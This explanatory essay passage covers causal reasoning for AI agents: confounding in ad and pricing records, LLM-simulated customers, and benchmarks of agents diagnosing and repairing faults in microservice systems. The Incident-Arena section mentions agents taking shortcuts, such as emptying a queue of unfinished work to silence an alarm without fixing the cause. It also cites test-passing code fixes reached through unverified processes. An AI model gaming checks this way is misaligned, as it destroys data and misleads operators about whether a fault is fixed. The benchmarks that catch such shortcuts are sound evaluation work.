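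The project could tell good emulations from bad ones only by comparing them with existing trials. An agent is most useful for questions that no trial has answered, where this comparison isn't possible. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* recommends treating such emulated results as hypotheses to confirm. A doctor who has to treat a patient today may have no better evidence, but an agent can at least state which unrecorded differences between patients would reverse its advice.

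## Advertising, pricing and computer operations

Businesses can often run experiments that doctors can't. An online shop, for example, can show an advertisement to a randomly chosen half of its visitors without harming anyone. But the shop also has records of who saw each advertisement and who bought something, and an agent managing the advertising budget may start with those records because they cost nothing extra.

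### Likely buyers and persuadable buyers

Suppose an agent can spend $500 on 1,000 advertisements for either of two groups:

| | Buy without the advertisement | Buy with it | Cost per recorded sale | Cost per extra sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 51% | $0.98 | $50 |
| Group B | 5% | 10% | $5.00 | $10 |

In group A, 510 people buy after seeing the advertisement, but 500 of them would have bought anyway, so it adds 10 sales. In group B, 100 people buy after seeing it, and it adds 50 sales. The records include every sale that followed an advertisement, whether or not the advertisement caused it. An agent that tried to minimise the cost per recorded sale would spend the whole budget on group A.

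Comparing people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't can be even more misleading. Suppose each group has 1,000 members, and an ad-placement system shows the advertisement to 900 people in group A and 100 in group B. Of the 1,000 people who see it, 469 buy, compared with 95 of the 1,000 who don't. The advertisement seems to raise sales by 394%. But 455 of the people who saw it would have bought anyway, so its lift (the percentage by which it raises sales among those who see it) is only 3%. The intention to buy distorts this comparison much as the severity of the illness does in confounding by indication.

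### Field experiments at eBay and Facebook

Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is probably going to eBay already. If eBay pays for an advertisement above the free link, some of these people will click on it, and the records will credit the advertisement with whatever they buy.

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report large field experiments at eBay that measured the effect of search advertisements. Those tied to brand names had no measurable short-term benefit. Those on other searches won over new and infrequent customers, but eBay spent most of the money on frequent customers, whom the advertisements didn't influence, so the average return was negative. Non-experimental methods had put the returns several times too high. A little-known shop might gain more from the same advertisements, because fewer people would look for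 it unprompted.

Better statistics might seem able to correct such estimates without an experiment. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, checked this at Facebook using 663 large randomised trials. They applied current observational methods to data with over 5,000 recorded features per user and compared the estimates with the trials' results. Marketers call the steps from first interest to purchase a funnel, and the errors were large at every stage of it:

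| Stage | Median lift in the trials | Median error of the observational estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Upper funnel (first interest) | 28% | 115 percentage points |
| Middle of the funnel | 19% | 107 percentage points |
| Lower funnel (such as purchases) | 6% | 62 percentage points |

An error of 62 percentage points could make a campaign that raised purchases by 6% appear to have raised them by 68%. Gordon and colleagues conclude that observational methods may not work until advertising platforms record details of the auctions that decide who sees which advertisement. Thousands of other features did not make up for the missing auction details, so an agent with the same data would need to withhold the advertisement from some people at random to measure its effect.

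### Prices and simulated customers

Sales records can also mislead an agent that sets prices. Suppose a hotel sells 90 rooms a night at $200 in summer and 40 a night at $100 in winter. Higher prices coincide with more guests, but only because the hotel charges more when many people want to travel. An agent that relied on this correlation would raise the winter price and probably lose most of the winter guests.

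The hotel could learn the effect of its prices by varying them at random within each season, but it might lose bookings or annoy its guests. Asking a language model to play the customer is cheaper, and several companies now sell such simulations.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested the idea on 40 grocery and household products. They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, that it was a customer and asked whether it would buy each product at a given price. Prices ranged from zero to twice the regular price in steps of 20%, and the model answered 50 times at each. They also surveyed 991 Americans, who saw randomly chosen prices for the same products. People became less willing to buy as the price rose, whereas the model became more likely to say it would buy at first and then less likely, even when the zero price was excluded.

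To find out why, the researchers asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the stated price was higher, the model also filled in a longer shelf life for the product, a higher price paid by the customer last time and a higher price for a competing product. These things may well go together in real shops, but they led the simulated customer to treat a higher price as a sign of a more expensive shop rather than a worse deal. The same problem arose with the simulated vitamin-takers who also exercised more.

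According to Gui and Toubia, the prompt is ambiguous. "The product is currently priced at $4.99" could describe a price that a shop happens to charge, in which case the answer is P(buy | price = $4.99), or a price that somebody has set, in which case the answer is P(buy | do(price = $4.99)). Even a perfect model can't give both answers to the same prompt.

One remedy is to fill in the missing details. Describing the customer's age, income and similar traits improved the demand curve but didn't correct it. Stating the price of a competing product created a new problem, because simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its competitor and never bought it when it cost more, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In another test, the model's error first fell and then rose as the researchers increased the number of traits in the prompt from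 14 to 30.

Their preferred remedy is to tell the model that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer sees only one price. This reduced the error of every model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. They also trained GPT-4o-mini further (fine-tuning) on the survey answers for some product types and tested it on the others. The table shows the average error in the predicted probability of a purchase. The fine-tuned models received the same kind of prompt in training and testing.

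| | Prompt without the experimental design | Prompt with the experimental design |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned on the survey | 0.134 | 0.113 |
| Fine-tuned on the survey and Amazon purchases | 0.233 | 0.120 |

The errors in the first row are very large. The model's original error of 0.532 was worse than the error from predicting 50% for every product at every price, which could never exceed 0.5. Part of the improvement to 0.397 may come from another change in the prompt, which told the model to act as an expert on customers instead of as a customer.

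The last row is better evidence for the remedy. The Amazon records included purchases but not decisions not to buy, so they were a poor guide to how price affects demand. Adding them raised the error from 0.134 to 0.233 with the ordinary prompt, but only from 0.113 to 0.120 when the prompt described the experiment. The description seems to have helped the model distinguish the two kinds of data.

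The ambiguity doesn't depend on the model, but these figures come from older models. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) uses the same demand curve to test other prompt designs and tries a common design on several newer models. A pricing agent could reasonably use simulated customers to choose which prices to try, but it would still need real customers to find out which price works.

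### One fault and many alarms

Large online services usually consist of many small programs, called microservices, that send each other requests. If one fails, the programs that depend on it also slow down or return errors, and many alarms go off at about the same time. The program with the most alarms is often not the one that failed.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, describe a test case of this kind in a simulated online shop. The researchers' agent had to find the cause of slow responses:

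1. A disk problem slowed down one of the machines that stored the shop's database.
2. Programs that needed data from that machine had to wait for it.
3. Some customers' requests became much slower, which was the only visible symptom.
4. The agent searched the shop's programs for anything unusual and found that the one serving advertisements looked abnormal.
5. It blamed that program and never examined the storage machines.

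The advertising program always raised many alarms, even when the system was healthy, so they were weak evidence of a new fault. Comparing them with alarms from a healthy period would have shown this. Restarting the program would not have made the slow disk any faster.

The agent found the right machine when the researchers added two safeguards. They gave it an overview of the available data before its first query, and they told it to check for common mistakes before starting and to reconcile its answer with the evidence before finishing.

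In their main study, Lu and colleagues analysed 5,000 diagnoses of faults planted in a train-booking system. With the same agent software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the faulty program in 90.0% of 500 cases and Qwen3.5-Plus, an Alibaba model, in 79.2%. The researchers then classified the mistakes in all 154 wrong diagnoses. One diagnosis could contain several:

| Mistake | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 wrong) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 wrong) |
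|---|---|---|
| Blamed the noisiest program instead of a quieter cause | 42% | 33% |
| Confused the calling program's side of a fault with the called program's | 86% | 62% |
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |
| Took silence as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |

Blaming the noisiest program was common among wrong diagnoses but rare overall, at about 4% of all cases for Claude and 7% for Qwen. Confusing the two sides of a request was more common. If program A requests data from program B and gets no answer, A may report the error even though the fault is in B. A program that has stopped completely can mislead in the same way, because it doesn't report errors.

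The safeguards raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of test, model and agent software that the researchers tried. The safeguards didn't significantly reduce confusion about the two sides of a request, perhaps because they mainly help an agent collect evidence, not interpret it.

### What the diagnosis scores measure

OpenRCA, an older and harder test, contains 335 failures from a telecom company, a bank and an online marketplace. The agent gets recorded logs and measurements and may have to name the faulty component, the cause and the time of the failure. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran five models on it. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 12.5% of the cases completely right. In 39.9% of all 1,675 runs, the agent mistook a symptom for the cause, typically by stopping at the first anomaly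 it found. Warning Claude Sonnet 4 about this and other common mistakes didn't help. The model mentioned the warnings in its reasoning but still misinterpreted the data.

Scores have risen since then. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA Leaderboard* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) cites a system that solves 34% to 47% of the cases, depending on the company, but only 10% to 16% without its knowledge base about faults.

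Gopal and Krishnan tested more directly how much such knowledge helps. They gave a model the correct answers to one group of marketplace failures and had it report what evidence the agent had missed or misread. From these reports they extracted rules for telling one fault from another. On a second installation of the same marketplace, the rules raised the number of fully solved cases from 11 (14.1%) to 28 (35.9%). Rules written from only the names of the faults and measurements raised the share to 19.2%. The more useful rules are themselves associations between symptoms and faults. They carried over because the two installations had the same layout and kinds of fault, so they might fail on a system with a different design.

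The same study casts doubt on a popular rule of thumb that the agent was instructed to follow, which is to keep any candidate whose anomaly appeared first. A cause comes before its effects, but the first anomaly in the records may be unrelated, or the monitoring may have missed the cause at first. Removing this instruction gave a net gain of eight solved cases, and removing the whole five-step procedure that contained it gave a gain of 11. Neither result was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

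In IBM's benchmark *ITBench* (2025), agents resolved only 11.4% of the reliability scenarios. Current models score higher on a diagnosis test with 59 incidents that IBM and the testing company Artificial Analysis later built from it. The best model scored 47% in May 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol now ranks first with 56.2%, just ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

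These percentages aren't the share of incidents that a model diagnosed correctly. A model scores zero if it misses any true cause. If it finds them all, its score is

true causes named / all causes named

An agent that always found the one true cause but also listed one symptom would therefore score 50%. This scoring suits a test about causes because an agent can't earn full marks by listing everything that looks wrong. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes an incident in which seven alarms went off for high error rates because somebody had taken servers offline by mistake.

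More investigation doesn't reliably improve scores. In the May results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 and scored 46%. Artificial Analysis found that models which investigated too long tended to list symptoms that had merely occurred at the same time.

Some scoring methods reward an agent for describing the symptom well. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), users couldn't upload files because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. A model correctly reported that uploads were failing but attributed the failures to a vague "backend service, API, or database" problem. It still scored highly because the automatic scoring counted words that its answer shared with the correct one.

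An agent can also name the right program without tracing how the fault spread. Lu and colleagues cite results from OpenRCA 2.0, the successor to OpenRCA, in which agents named a correct program in 76.0% of cases but traced a verified path from it to the symptoms in only 61.5%. Similarly, *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study of agents that fix code, in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the fixes that passed their tests, depending on the model, came from a chaotic or unverified process.

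The best current models avoid the simplest mistake, which is to blame a harmless change because it came just before a failure. Edge Delta's *RCA Bench* (2026) gives a model the recent changes to a program and tests whether it can identify the one that broke it. There may be 40 changes, and a harmless one may have gone live 30 seconds before the failure began. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon passed every trial in October 2026. The test has only 36 scenarios and comes from a monitoring company, but perfect scores would be very unlikely if these models simply blamed the latest change.

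### From diagnosis to repair

An agent that has found the cause of a fault can still choose the wrong repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents led to an invalid recovery action. In another study, on live databases, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

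In Incident-Arena, agents repair copies of real business software, including an online shop, while simulated customers keep using it. Each agent has an hour. The system must then work properly for another three minutes without the agent's help. The checks also restart the repaired program or trigger the fault again, and confirm that the agent stayed within its permissions and did not damage protected data. These checks catch shortcuts such as emptying a queue of unfinished work, which can silence an alarm without fixing the cause.

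The best of ten model configurations passed 64.3% of the time. Because there were only 20 tasks, this figure could easily be off by ten points or more. The failures included wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and repairs that broke something else.

A repair can also work without a correct diagnosis. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that on an earlier benchmark, SREGym, the best agents diagnosed up to 72.6% of the faults but fixed up to 78.5%. For example, undoing all of the day's changes removes a bad change even if nobody knows which one it was.

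Tian and colleagues' own test is much harder. About 60 faults occur within an hour, with roughly six active at any one time, and each lasts four to twelve minutes. An agent gets a third of a point for linking a fault to its alarms, another third for then locating it, and the last third for repairing it in time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of the alarms could have come from more than one active fault, so timing alone often couldn't show which alarms belonged together.

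The agents located many faults but almost never repaired one before it ended. This is probably largely because they could act only once every two minutes, and repairing the code took several steps. Few real services have 60 faults in an hour, so the score is weak evidence of how agents would cope with an ordinary day.

Faults that end without a repair create another spurious association. Suppose half of a company's outages end within ten minutes whatever anyone does, and an agent restarts the advertising program each time. Half of its restarts will seem to work. If it saves those cases as successes, it may keep restarting the same program in later outages. Tian and colleagues avoid this false credit by counting a repair only if the agent finished it before the fault was due to end. An agent handling a real outage doesn't know when the fault would have ended by itself. It could learn more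 about whether restarts help by sometimes waiting instead, but few companies would agree to that during an outage.

### How cheaply an action can be tested and undone

Advertising is the easiest of these activities to test. An agent can withhold an advertisement from randomly chosen people and stop a campaign at any time, losing only some money. But the effects are small. If 1% of people buy a product without the advertisement and the advertisement raises that share by 6%, to 1.06%, an experiment needs about 440,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A small shop seldom has that many customers, so it has to test bigger changes or rely on other companies' experiments.

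Prices are almost as easy to vary, but the effects of a change are harder to undo. The hotel can end a discount tomorrow, but guests who saw the lower price may wait for it to return. A competitor may also lower its own prices in response, and a test on a few nights wouldn't show the effect of that.

A good repair to a computer system often has a large, visible effect within minutes, so an agent can learn from a single attempt. The agent may also have a copy of the system where it can apply the repair, reverse it and see whether the fault returns, which a doctor can't do with a patient. On the live system, the harm from a mistake depends on the action. If the agent restarts the wrong program, customers may lose a few seconds and the agent learns that it was wrong. If it deletes a queue of unprocessed orders, the alarm may stop, but the orders are lost unless there is a backup.
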